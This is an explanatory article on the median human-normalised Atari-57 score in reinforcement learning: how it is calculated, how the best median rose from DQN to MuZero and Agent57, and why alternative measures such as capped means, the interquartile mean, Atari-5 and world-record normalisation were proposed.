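# The median Atari-57 score as a measure of AI progress

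## What is the median Atari-57 score, and how is it calculated?

The median Atari-57 score summarises how well a learning program plays 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers convert the program's result on each game to a percentage, where 0% is the score from random button-pressing and 100% is the score of a reference human player. They then rank the 57 percentages and take the middle one. A median of 150% means that, on at least 29 of the games, the program beat random play by at least one and a half times as much as the human did.

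Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) call the median the most common summary score for these games in *Atari-5*. People who study the pace of AI have measured progress by plotting the best median yet achieved against time. Dorner (2021), for example, fitted growth rates to this curve in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. The underlying scale is still in use. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used it to make results from 26 of the games comparable in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

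### How a program learns a game

The programs learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program, or agent, is not shown the correct moves. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. In an Atari game, the reward is usually the change in score from one moment to the next. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over, and the agent's result on a game is its total score per episode, averaged over many episodes.

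The deep Q-network, or DQN, made these games famous. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind presented this agent in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Its neural network takes the screen as input and estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Training moves the estimate for a chosen action slightly towards the reward actually received plus 0.99 times the network's highest estimate for the new screen. The factor of 0.99 makes distant points count for slightly less. The agent starts by acting entirely at random. The share of random actions then falls to 10% and stays there, so the agent keeps trying actions that its current estimates would rule out.

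Agents play the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on an existing emulator (a program that imitates the console) and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They wanted a test of general ability, with tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems that arise in practice, and made by someone independent. The last condition guards against experimenter's bias, because researchers who write both the test and the program being tested can easily end up with a test that suits the program. Bellemare and colleagues observed that most tasks in the AI competitions of the time came from the research community and so reflected what that community already worked on. Atari's programmers had no stake in how AI programs performed. They wrote the games for human customers,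 so people are known to be able to learn them, as Aitchison and colleagues point out.

An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the emulator produces 60 images per second. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which gives 18 actions. DQN received the images in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It was given the last four together because a single image does not show which way a ball is travelling. It chose an action on every fourth image and repeated that action in between. It also received the score, the number of available actions and, during training, the number of lives left. It had no information about what any action did. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) contrasts this with a person sitting down to play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball and paddle, who already knows from life how a ball bounces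 off a wall.

An agent that maximizes its score may not be playing the game well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) warns that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human player would consider the goal.

The set grew to 57 games more or less by accretion. Mnih and colleagues used 49, the ones for which they had earlier methods' results to compare against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) added eight, and later researchers mostly kept the enlarged set.

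In the standard set-up, researchers train a separate network from scratch on each game. Mnih and colleagues did this using the same network design, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings such as how large each adjustment should be) for every game. They chose the hyperparameters through an informal search on five games and left them unchanged for the rest. The median therefore measures how widely a learning method works, not whether one trained system can do many things. It measures this only if researchers keep the settings the same across games, and Machado and colleagues found cases where researchers had tuned them game by game.

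Training 57 players is also expensive. Aitchison and colleagues counted 17 algorithms with full results on the website Papers with Code, and only one came from a group outside Google or DeepMind.

### From points to percentages

Points in one game mean nothing in another. A game of Pong ends somewhere between −21 and 21, while scores in Chopper Command can run to 999,900, according to Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. To make them comparable, Mnih and colleagues used this formula, which became the standard one:

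human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's average score on a game, "random" is the average score from random actions, and "human" is the reference player's average. Subtracting the random score matters in games like Pong, for which *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists averages of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the reference human. An agent that averages zero has covered 20.7 of the 35.3 points between them, or 59%, whereas dividing the agent's score by the human's would give 0%. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier tried dividing by the random player's score alone, but random play scores close to zero in Freeway, so modest results there produced normalized scores in the thousands.

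Scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. On Skiing, one of Wang and colleagues' agents averaged −19,949.9, compared with −17,098.1 for random play and −4,336.9 for the human, which gives a score of −22%.

Mnih and colleagues based the human reference score on a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The reference score is the average over those episodes. To match the agent's conditions as far as possible, the tester used the same emulator at normal speed, with no sound and no pausing, saving or reloading. Bellemare and colleagues' earlier human comparison had used a beginner who had never used an Atari 2600. A score of 100% therefore equals the tester's average after about two hours of practice, and Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Agent57* that this may understate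 what people can do.

Mnih and colleagues also had to choose how often the random player would act. They had it pick a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When it picked sixty times a second instead, DQN's percentage changed by more than five per cent in only six games.

Breakout shows how large the percentages can get. In Wang and colleagues' table random play scores 1.7 points and the human 30.5. Suppose an agent scores 864:

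(864 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 862.3 / 28.8 = 29.94, or 2,994%

The formula divides the agent's lead over random play by the human's lead, which is just 28.8 points, so the result does not mean the agent played "thirty times better" in any everyday sense.

When the gap between the human and random scores is small, the result is also sensitive to the choice of human reference. The original 2015 table of human scores, which van Hasselt and colleagues reprint, lists 31.8 for Breakout. With that reference, the same 864 points come to 2,865%. The effect is larger in Boxing, where the human reference is 4.3 in the older table and 12.1 in Wang and colleagues', so an agent averaging 71.83 scores 1,708% with the first and 598% with the second. Later work such as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) took its human and random scores from Wang and colleagues, but anyone comparing early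 results should check which table each result uses.

### The median and the mean

With 57 percentages in hand, a researcher still has to boil them down to one. Take five invented games:

| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 200 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| C | −20 | 10 | 13 | 110% |
| D | 500 | 2,500 | 4,100 | 180% |
| E | 2 | 32 | 902 | 3,000% |

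The median is the third of the five values in order, 110%. (For an even number of games, it would be the average of the middle two.) The mean is the sum divided by five, or 3,350 / 5 = 670%. Four of the five games lie far below 670%, so the mean describes typical performance poorly and mostly reflects the score on game E. If the agent doubles its percentage on E to 6,000%, the mean jumps to 1,270% and the median stays at 110%. If the agent instead improves on C from 110% to 150%, the median rises by 40 points and the mean by only 8.

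The same thing happens with real results. Wang and colleagues' strongest agent had a mean of 591.9% over the 57 games and a median of 172.1%. Its raw scores work out to about 4,831% on Gopher, 4,520% on Asterix and 3,998% on Demon Attack, and those three games account for 234 of the 592 points in the mean. The median is the agent's score on Frostbite, the 29th game in the ranking, where 7,413 points against a human 4,334.7 give 172.1%. Bellemare and colleagues had met the problem in their first experiments, when one method looked far superior on average entirely because of Zaxxon.

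The median is less affected by extreme scores than the mean, but it doesn't reflect how far the other games' scores lie from the middle. For that reason, Fan recommends reporting both.

The starting point of each test game also affects the median. In ALE games as first released, the same actions from the same start always produce the same result, so an agent could in principle memorise a sequence of moves. Testers therefore vary the start. Under no-op starts, the game runs for a random number of idle steps, up to 30, before the agent takes over. Under human starts, the agent begins from positions sampled from an expert's play. The agent with the 172.1% median achieved it under no-op starts, but its median under human starts was 115.3%. If the two scores were mistakenly plotted on the same chart, the difference could look like a year's progress.

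### Frames, compute and the clock

A score also depends on how much the agent practiced. Practice is usually measured in frames, where one frame is one image from the emulator. The first ALE experiments counted episodes instead, which Machado and colleagues explain is misleading because in many games a better player survives longer. An agent that learns quickly therefore gets more experience from the same number of episodes, an advantage that counting frames removes.

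Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, this is 926 hours, or about 38.6 days, of non-stop play. For all 57 games together, it is roughly six years of play. The human tester practiced each game for two hours, or 432,000 frames.

Two slips in the literature can confuse readers. Dorner gives the 200-million-frame budget as 38.6 hours, but the unit should be days. The same passage equates 90 billion frames, 450 times as many, with 47.6 years, whereas 450 times 38.6 hours is only about two years. Mnih and colleagues describe around 38 days of play as 50 million frames because they counted only the frames on which DQN chose an action, one in four. Van Hasselt and colleagues convert the 50 million steps to 200 million frames.

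Days of play measure the agent's experience, not the wall-clock time that training takes. Van Hasselt and colleagues needed about a week per game on a single graphics processor to train on 38.6 days of play. The emulator accounts for little of that week. Bellemare and colleagues ran it at up to 6,000 frames a second, and at that speed 200 million frames take a little over nine hours. Most of the remaining time goes on the network's calculations.

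Compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, which depends on the hardware and how long it runs. Frames, compute and wall-clock time can vary independently. Spreading the same training over ten machines may finish it in a fraction of the time, with the same number of frames and about the same compute. Training on 200 million frames can also take far more compute if the network is larger or the agent learns from each stored frame many times.

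## How has the best median score risen since 2015?

The best median rose from 79% for DQN in 2015 to 434% for Ape-X at the end of 2017, and to around 2,000% by the end of 2019. It has hardly risen since. Most later developers pursued other goals, such as beating the human reference on every game or reaching a good score after less play.

### Who plotted the curve

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published an early chart of the median in a blog post at the start of 2017. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) explains that most AI papers describe ways to make a system slightly more capable. Few examine how much of the past improvement came from hardware, algorithms or data, or where the trend is heading, although the effects of AI on society depend partly on how soon new abilities arrive. Brundage therefore extended the mean and median Atari trends by eye to the end of the year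 and published the forecast so that anyone could check it.

Brundage counted a result if one learning program had learned between 49 and 57 games with one set of hyperparameters, and treated the median as more meaningful than the mean.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation in the United States, gathered the same kind of data across the whole field. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a public notebook of results in image recognition, translation, speech, games and other areas. Eckersley and Nasser started by collecting data, which they hoped would eventually help people understand what AI was likely to bring. For Atari, they wrote a program that read tables pasted in from research papers, and they labelled each result by its test condition, no-op starts or human starts. They also merged in measurements that Brundage kept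 with Jack Clark. The EFF worked on the notebook only during 2017 and now keeps it online as an archive. Brundage cites it and the AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, as signs that people were starting to take measuring progress more seriously.

### 2015 to 2017: learning more from 200 million frames

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, set the medians published for earlier agents beside those of their own agent, Ape-X. Their comparison covers both test conditions:

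| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 79% | 68% |
| Prioritized Dueling | November 2015 | 200 million | 172% | 115% |
| C51 | July 2017 | 200 million | 178% | 125% |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 200 million | 223% | 153% |
| Ape-X | Late 2017 | 22.8 billion | 434% | 358% |

The original DQN paper covered only 49 games, so the 79% comes from later runs on the full set. The table leaves out three agents from the same comparison. Gorila, an early attempt to spread DQN over many machines, had results for only 49 games. A3C had a median of 117%, but only for human starts. UNREAL reached 331% under no-op starts in 2016, but its developers tuned the hyperparameters separately for each game, which breaks the rule that makes the median a test of generality.

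Three changes to DQN, used together, raised the median score from 79% to 172%. One of them, double Q-learning, corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of the next screen. DQN takes the highest of its estimates for the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double Q-learning uses one copy of the network to choose the action and a second copy to estimate its value. Another change, the "dueling" network, has two branches, one that estimates how good the current situation is and one that estimates how much each action would add to that.

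The third change was to replay surprising experience more often. DQN stores its last million transitions, each a record of one step: what was on the screen, what the agent did, what reward it received and what the screen showed next. It trains on random batches of 32 transitions and reuses each transition eight times on average. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, reasoned that an agent has more to learn from some transitions than from others. Ideally, it would replay the ones that teach it the most, but nobody can measure that directly. As a stand-in, they used the size of the network's error on each transition, which is the gap between the network's estimate for an action and the target that training moves it towards.

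The chance of drawing transition i is then

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant, which gives even well-predicted transitions some chance of another look. The exponent α sets how strongly the method favours surprises. At α = 0 every transition is equally likely. In the version of the method that did best, α was 0.6, so an error ten times as large makes a transition about four times as likely to come up. Always replaying the largest error would be simpler, but Schaul and colleagues found that it concentrates training on a small part of the memory and reacts badly to noise. They also made smaller adjustments for the transitions they oversampled, because a network that sees rare events too often will overestimate how common they are.

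Prioritized replay raised the median of an agent with double Q-learning from 111% to 128% under human starts, and the new agent reached its predecessor's level after 38% of the training. Adding prioritized replay to plain DQN raised the median over 49 games from 48% to 106%. Prioritized Dueling, the agent at the top of the no-op column, also used prioritized replay but scored 115% under human starts in the same month, so it does not hold the human-starts record for 2015.

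The best median in the no-op column barely changes over the next twenty months. C51, which had a median of 178%, estimates the probability of each of 51 possible values of an action's future reward, whereas DQN makes a single estimate. C51 can therefore distinguish an action that reliably earns a little from one that usually earns nothing but occasionally earns a lot.

Rainbow combined double Q-learning, prioritized replay, the dueling network and C51's distributions with two other existing ideas, multi-step learning and noisy networks. Multi-step learning uses the rewards from several consecutive steps before relying on an estimate, so the agent learns faster which earlier actions led to a reward. Noisy networks add random variation to the network so that the agent tries new actions. Rainbow's developers also tested the agent with each component removed in turn, and Horgan and colleagues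 report that prioritized replay mattered most.

### Late 2017 to 2019: many games at once

Ape-X nearly doubled Rainbow's median with few new ideas about learning. Horgan and colleagues mainly gave the agent much more experience to learn from. DQN alternates between playing one copy of a game and learning from it. In Ape-X, 360 copies of the agent, called actors, each play their own copy of the game on a separate processor core, together producing about 50,000 frames a second. They send their transitions to a shared memory. A single learner draws the transitions with the largest prediction errors, updates the network and sends the new version to the actors every few seconds.

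In Ape-X, the actors set the initial priority of each new transition, using estimates they already compute in order to play. Under the older scheme, new transitions entered the memory with the highest priority and kept it until the learner sampled them, so with 360 actors the learner would have spent its time on the newest transitions. The actors also explore at different rates, with the share of random actions ranging from 40% to less than 0.1%, so the memory holds both highly exploratory play and long games with few random moves.

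Ape-X's actors produce about 12,500 transitions a second and its learner processes about 9,700, so on average it uses each transition less than once, whereas DQN uses each one eight times. The learner samples transitions according to their priority, and some are discarded without ever being used. This is wasteful when play is limited but works well when it is plentiful, and Ape-X played 114 times as many frames as Rainbow.

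The rise from UNREAL to Ape-X also depends on the test condition. The median rose 31% under no-op starts (331% to 434%) and 43% under human starts (250% to 358%). Brundage gives the best median of 2016 as about 150%, or about 250% for agents tuned game by game. The second number matches UNREAL's result under human starts, so comparing it with Ape-X's no-op score of 434% mixes the two conditions and gives a rise of 74%.

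The medians for the next group of agents come from two papers. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran R2D2 and several of its variants themselves to compare them with their Agent57. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) introduced the agent MEME and calculated medians for other agents from their published game-by-game scores. Both papers give one main median per agent and none for human starts, so these figures should be compared with the no-op column of the first table.

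| Agent | Year | Frames per game | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2018 | Billions | 1,936% |
| MuZero | 2019 | 20 billion | 2,041% or 2,382% |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 2020 | Billions | 2,358% |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 90 billion | 1,933% |
| Muesli | 2021 | 200 million | 1,077% |
| MuZero Reanalyse | 2021 | 200 million | 1,006% |
| MEME | 2022 | 200 million | 848% |
| MEME | 2022 | 1 billion | 1,185% |

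R2D2's median is about four and a half times Ape-X's, the largest step on the curve. Like Ape-X, R2D2 has many actors and one learner, but it adds a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the current game's past screens from step to step. DQN receives only the last four images, so it has no record of anything that left the screen earlier. To train the recurrent network, the learner has to replay stretches of consecutive play, because single transitions contain no history.

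All the agents above estimate how good each action is and choose accordingly. MuZero also learns a model of the game, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and uses it to look several moves ahead before choosing. Chess programs look ahead in much the same way, but they start with the rules, while MuZero has to learn its model from play.

The table gives two medians for MuZero, 2,382% from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues and 2,041% from Kapturowski and colleagues. The first group took the scores from the MuZero developers' 2019 preprint and the second from their 2020 journal article, which may explain the gap. With the higher figure, MuZero holds the record, narrowly ahead of the R2D2 variant from 2020, but with the lower one it trails that variant by more than 300 points.

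### 2020 to 2022: other goals

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games, but its median is slightly below that of R2D2, the agent it builds on. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues focused on the lowest-scoring games, where earlier agents had often learned nothing. The median is the score on the 29th-ranked game, so improvements at the bottom of the ranking don't change it.

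Agent57 gets an extra, internal reward for reaching screens that are new to it, either within the current episode or over its whole training. This keeps it exploring in games where hundreds of actions may pass before the first point. It learns 32 policies at once, with different weights on novelty and different discount factors. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one policy, favouring those that have recently scored well but still testing the others.

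DQN used a discount factor of 0.99, which means a reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds of play, counts for 37% of its value. Agent57's discount factor can go as high as 0.9999, where the same reward counts for 99%. A high factor suits Skiing, where the whole reward arrives at the end of the run, but it made R2D2 unstable when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used it for every game.

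They tested the controller separately by adding it to a version of R2D2 that had no reward for novelty. The controller chose only the discount factor, and the median rose from 1,458% to 2,358%. The table lists this variant as "R2D2 (bandit)", after the bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Adjusting this one setting for each game therefore raised the median more than the full Agent57 did, though the variant still scored below the human reference on three games.

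These scores are also somewhat inflated. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged each agent's results over several training runs and reported the highest point that average reached during training, so an agent's score did not drop if it later got worse.

After 2020, researchers turned towards getting high scores from less play. Muesli and MuZero Reanalyse both passed 1,000% with 200 million frames, the same number with which Rainbow had scored 223% four years earlier. Both learn a model of the game, as MuZero does. MuZero Reanalyse also uses its latest model to recompute the training targets for old stretches of play, so that old experience stays useful as the agent improves.

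Kapturowski and colleagues designed MEME to beat the human reference on all 57 games, as Agent57 had, but with far fewer frames. Each episode trains all 32 of MEME's policies, whereas in Agent57 it trains only the policy that played it. MEME also passes new information through the network faster, with a check that ignores any update that would push an estimate further from that of a slower-changing copy of the network. Removing the faster updates and the check together hurt the agent more than removing any other part. MEME beat the human reference on every game within 390 million frames. Its median is lower than Muesli's at 200 million frames and lower than Agent57's at the end of training, so a chart of the best median would not show MEME.

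### 2025 and 2026

Researchers do still report the median over all 57 games, but it has moved to the back of the paper. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, lead with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results after the top and bottom quarters are dropped. Their main chart covers 55 games because some of the older agents lacked full training curves for Defender and Surround. An appendix gives final scores for all 57, with these medians:

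| Agent | Year | Median at 200 million frames, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 59% |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 149% |
| MEME | 2022 | 831% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 833% |
| Beyond the Rainbow (BTR) | 2024 | 420% |
| BTR with RISE | 2025 | 613% |

In a third test condition, called sticky actions, the emulator ignores the agent's choice at random moments and repeats the agent's previous action, which also guards against memorised moves. Clark and colleagues also used scores from the end of training, whereas some earlier work used the best score. DQN and Rainbow score well below their 79% and 223% in the first table, while MEME's score hardly changes, from 848% to 831%. A chart that combined DQN's score from the old tables with a new agent's score from this one would therefore understate the progress between them.

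RISE, the paper's new method, gives an agent a memory like R2D2's with much less computation. Training a recurrent network on images takes a lot of computation because the learner has to process a long run of past screens again whenever the network changes. Clark and colleagues instead pass each screen once through a fixed, ready-made image-recognition network and store the result, a list of 512 numbers. The recurrent part takes the last 160 of these lists as input, while a second, trainable part processes the current images.

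Adding RISE to BTR, an extension of Rainbow, raised the median by 46% and the interquartile mean by 36%. On Frostbite the agent's score rose from 13,768 points to 40,341, or from 321% to 943% of the human reference, but on Breakout it fell from 613 points to 509. Clark and colleagues wanted the best agent that a single desktop computer could train within a day, rather than a record score, and DreamerV3 and MEME are well ahead in their own table. DreamerV3 also learns a model of the game and practises on play that the model generates.

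None of these agents comes near the medians of 2019 and 2020. The highest median in the comparisons above is still MuZero's 2,382% or, if the lower calculation for MuZero is right, the R2D2 variant's 2,358%. Both agents trained on billions of frames per game. Among agents limited to 200 million frames, Muesli has the highest median, 1,077% in 2021.

The newest agent, Wayfarer, has no Atari-57 median because its main results cover only ten games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presented it in October 2026. Wayfarer learns options, which are skills that take many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and that the agent can choose as if each were a single action. In most earlier work, programmers specified the skills or the agent derived them from the game's rewards. Wayfarer does neither. It looks for features of its experience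 that change slowly, which tend to mark out regions of the game that are hard to travel between, and for each feature it learns one skill that increases it and one that decreases it. In Private Eye, a detective game, a single skill learned early in training took the player's character to a gun that the player needs. Reaching the gun one action at a time takes about 600 correct decisions in a row.

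Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten games that Agent57's developers had singled out as the hardest for learning programs, using sticky actions and 200 million frames per game. Wayfarer's median score was 69%, about the same as DreamerV3's and higher than Rainbow's. After 100 million frames per game, its median was 2.5 times that of a version without options. No agent in the comparison scored above zero on Pitfall!

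The ten-game median of 69% is far below 833% mostly because of the choice of games. DreamerV3's median over the same ten games works out at about 40%, based on the scores in Clark and colleagues' appendix.

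## What does the median leave out, and does 100% mean human level?

The median is not affected by how badly an agent does on its weakest games. A score of 100% means the agent matched one games tester who had practised for about two hours, and the best human players score far higher. The result also depends on how researchers run the test.

### The 28 weakest games

The median is the 29th of 57 scores, so an agent could score zero on the 28 games below it without changing its median. An agent that scores 1,000% on 29 games and 0% on the other 28 has a higher median than one that scores 900% on all 57.

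No leading agent is that lopsided, but the agents with the highest medians failed completely on some games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that MuZero beat the human reference on 51 games and R2D2 did so on 52. MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did about as well as random play on Venture.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built Agent57 to beat the reference on every game. Rewarding an agent for reaching new screens, as Agent57 does, helps in games where points are rare but can do harm in others. An earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU), had the same kind of reward and did no better than random play in Surround, where R2D2 got the best possible score. The player scores in Surround by boxing in an opponent, which resets the game, so an agent rewarded for new screens does better by wandering. NGU estimated both kinds of reward with a single network, whereas Agent57 uses separate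 networks for points and novelty and gets a nearly perfect score on Surround.

Agent57 passed the reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The other six took much longer, and the last of them, Skiing, took 78 billion.

### Which agent is best?

To show what Agent57 had achieved, its developers needed a summary that responds to the weak games. They used a capped score:

capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 100%), 0%)

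Capping counts any game score above 100% as 100% and any score below zero as zero. The mean of the capped scores can reach 100% only if the agent at least matches the reference on every game. The paper also lists low percentiles, such as the 20th, which is the score that about a fifth of the games fall below.

| Summary | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
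| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| 20th percentile | 325% | 304% | 215% | 171% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 117% | 115% | 76% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 50% | 0% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Games above the reference | 57 | 54 | 52 | 51 |

Of these four agents, MuZero ranks first by median and last by 20th percentile, and the reverse is true of Agent57. A chart of the best median would show no progress from MuZero to Agent57, while a chart of the capped mean would show a rise from 90% to the maximum.

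The capped mean also shows how far an agent fell short in the games it failed, which a count of games does not. MuZero and NGU each beat the reference on 51 of the 57 games, but MuZero's capped mean was 89.92% and NGU's was 95.1%. Each game where an agent beat the reference counts as 100%, so the shortfall comes entirely from the other six, where MuZero's capped scores averaged only about 4% and NGU's about 53%.

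Fan objects that the capped mean does not show how good an agent is once it has passed the reference. An agent with 101% on every game gets the same capped mean as one with 10,000% on every game, so the measure could not show any improvement after Agent57. Fan also objects that developers could raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle of the ranking.

Small differences between medians mean very little. R2D2 leads Agent57 by two points in the table above, but in the published scores that Aitchison and colleagues compiled, Agent57 leads R2D2, 1,976% to 1,927%.

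### The interquartile mean

Some of this instability comes from chance. Training starts from a network with random weights and involves random exploration, so the same program can get quite different scores on two runs. Full Atari-57 results take a lot of computation, and researchers usually report only a few runs per game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six for Agent57 and three for the other agents they trained themselves.

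In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argued that the field should report how uncertain its results are and replace the median with the interquartile mean, which Clark and colleagues put first in 2025. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from every run of every game. The median depends directly on only one or two games, so a lucky run on one of them moves it more than it moves the interquartile mean. Dropping the top quarter of scores also removes the enormous ones that distort the ordinary mean.

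Their test case was a smaller benchmark of 26 Atari games with a very short training allowance. They trained each of several agents 100 times per game, whereas most papers had used five runs or fewer. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see how much the summary score changed between samples. Conclusions drawn from comparing single reported medians often did not hold up once they accounted for this variation.

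The interquartile mean still leaves out the lowest-scoring games, though fewer of them than the median does. With one score for each of 57 games, it drops the lowest 14. MuZero's six failures would all be among them, so replacing those scores with zeros would not change the result.

### Five games instead of 57

Aitchison and colleagues asked how many games a researcher needs to predict the median. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 of the games. They then tried every set of five games that had enough data to find the one whose scores best predicted the median over the full collection of games.

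The winning set, which they named Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone (B), Name This Game (N), Phoenix (P), Q*bert (Q) and Double Dunk (D). If each letter stands for the agent's human-normalised score in per cent, the prediction is

log(1 + median) ≈ 0.382 log(1 + B) + 0.311 log(1 + N) + 0.124 log(1 + P) + 0.081 log(1 + Q) + 0.068 log(1 + D)

The logarithms keep one very large score from dominating the prediction. Doubling a high score on Battle Zone raises the predicted median by about 30%, and doubling the score on Phoenix raises it by about 9%.

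Atari-5's prediction is usually within about 10% of the true median. For MuZero, it gives 2,091% against a median of 2,041% in Aitchison and colleagues' data, and for Ape-X it gives 475% against 434%. Even a single game can predict the median fairly well. An agent's score on Name This Game, with almost no adjustment, does so with a typical error of 27%. The seven games from the first DQN experiments, which weren't chosen to predict the median, do worse, with an error of 39%.

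Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on a paper they had not used to build it. The predictions for the paper's four agents were all too low, by 13% to 26%, but the predicted order was right apart from one swap. The researchers suspect that the paper's test settings differed from those behind most of their data.

Five games can represent all 57 because scores on many games are correlated. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pacman, two maze games with nearly the same rules. The full set therefore contains far fewer than 57 independent tests, and an improvement that helps in one common type of game can raise many scores.

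The games that do not follow this pattern are mostly the hard ones. Atari-5 predicts scores poorly in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns any reward. Scores in those games also predict the median poorly, because most algorithms do no better there than random play. Algorithms that do well on Alien or Frostbite even tend to score lower on Skiing, where it is easy to learn to race straight to the bottom and ignore the penalties for missed gates, which is a poor strategy overall. The median mostly measures an ability that the ordinary games share and contains little information about the games that Agent57's developers cared about.

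### World records

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared the agents with the best human players. It took world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies and put them on the usual scale, with random play at 0% and the reference tester at 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder's lead over random play is about 44 times the tester's. The mean was 99,300%.

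They proposed measuring agents against the records instead:

record-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (record − random)

On this scale, Rainbow's published results have a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. The same results have a median of more than 200% on the usual scale. If the typical record is 44 times the tester's lead, the tester's median on the record scale is only about 2.3%, so Rainbow typically played better than the tester but far worse than the record holders.

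Toromanoff and colleagues also wrote a set of testing rules, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning), to make the comparison with records fairer. Its main change is to the time allowed for each game. Most researchers stop each game after 30 minutes and some after five, while people set their records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one.

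SABER lets a game run for up to 100 hours but ends it if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. The five-minute rule exists because of emulator faults. For example, Battle Zone can get stuck in a state where more than 20 hours of random play neither earns a point nor ends the game.

Under SABER, Rainbow's median was 2.83% of the record. Rainbow-IQN, Toromanoff and colleagues' extension of Rainbow, had a median of 3.13% and beat the record in four games. The evidence for its lead is weak, though they call it the new state of the art. They trained each agent only once on the full set of games. They did five runs each on 14 games, and the median's standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points, not much smaller than the 0.3-point lead. The variation is probably smaller over 58 games, but nobody measured it.

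The gap to the records is too large to be due to chance. Toromanoff and colleagues trace part of it to a common training shortcut, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1 so that games with large scores do not disrupt learning. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which the agent receives as 1, so it learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. Other failures occur because agents lack knowledge that people bring to a game. In River Raid, flying over a fuel container refuels the plane and lets the player continue for longer, but the agents shoot the containers for immediate points and soon run out of fuel.

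Later agents came much closer. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, gives figures on the record scale with each game capped at 200%:

| Agent | Year | Capped mean | Capped median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 2020 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| LBC | 2023 | 76.7% | 64.9% |

LBC is a successor to GDI, an agent Fan helped develop. Their mean scores are almost equal, but LBC does much better in the middle of the ranking.

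Agent57's uncapped mean on the record scale is 126%, according to Fan. A few very high scores produce that figure, so it doesn't show that the agent plays better than the champions. Fan counted at least 35 of the 57 records that the best learning agents had not broken.

Better learning methods explain only part of the rise from about 3% in 2019 to 44% for Agent57. Rainbow-IQN trained on 200 million frames per game, while Agent57 trained on up to 90 billion. Agent57's developers also reported its best result during training, whereas SABER averages scores over 100 consecutive games at a fixed point.

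Researchers have not agreed on the time limit either. Fan keeps the limit at 30 minutes, arguing that an agent in a game like Kangaroo may circle forever and that a good agent should score quickly. SABER's five-minute rule would not stop an agent that collects a small reward on every lap, and Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents do this in several games. But a 30-minute limit is unfair to the agent in any game where the human record took hours, so some of the 35 unbroken records may be unbroken because of the time limit.

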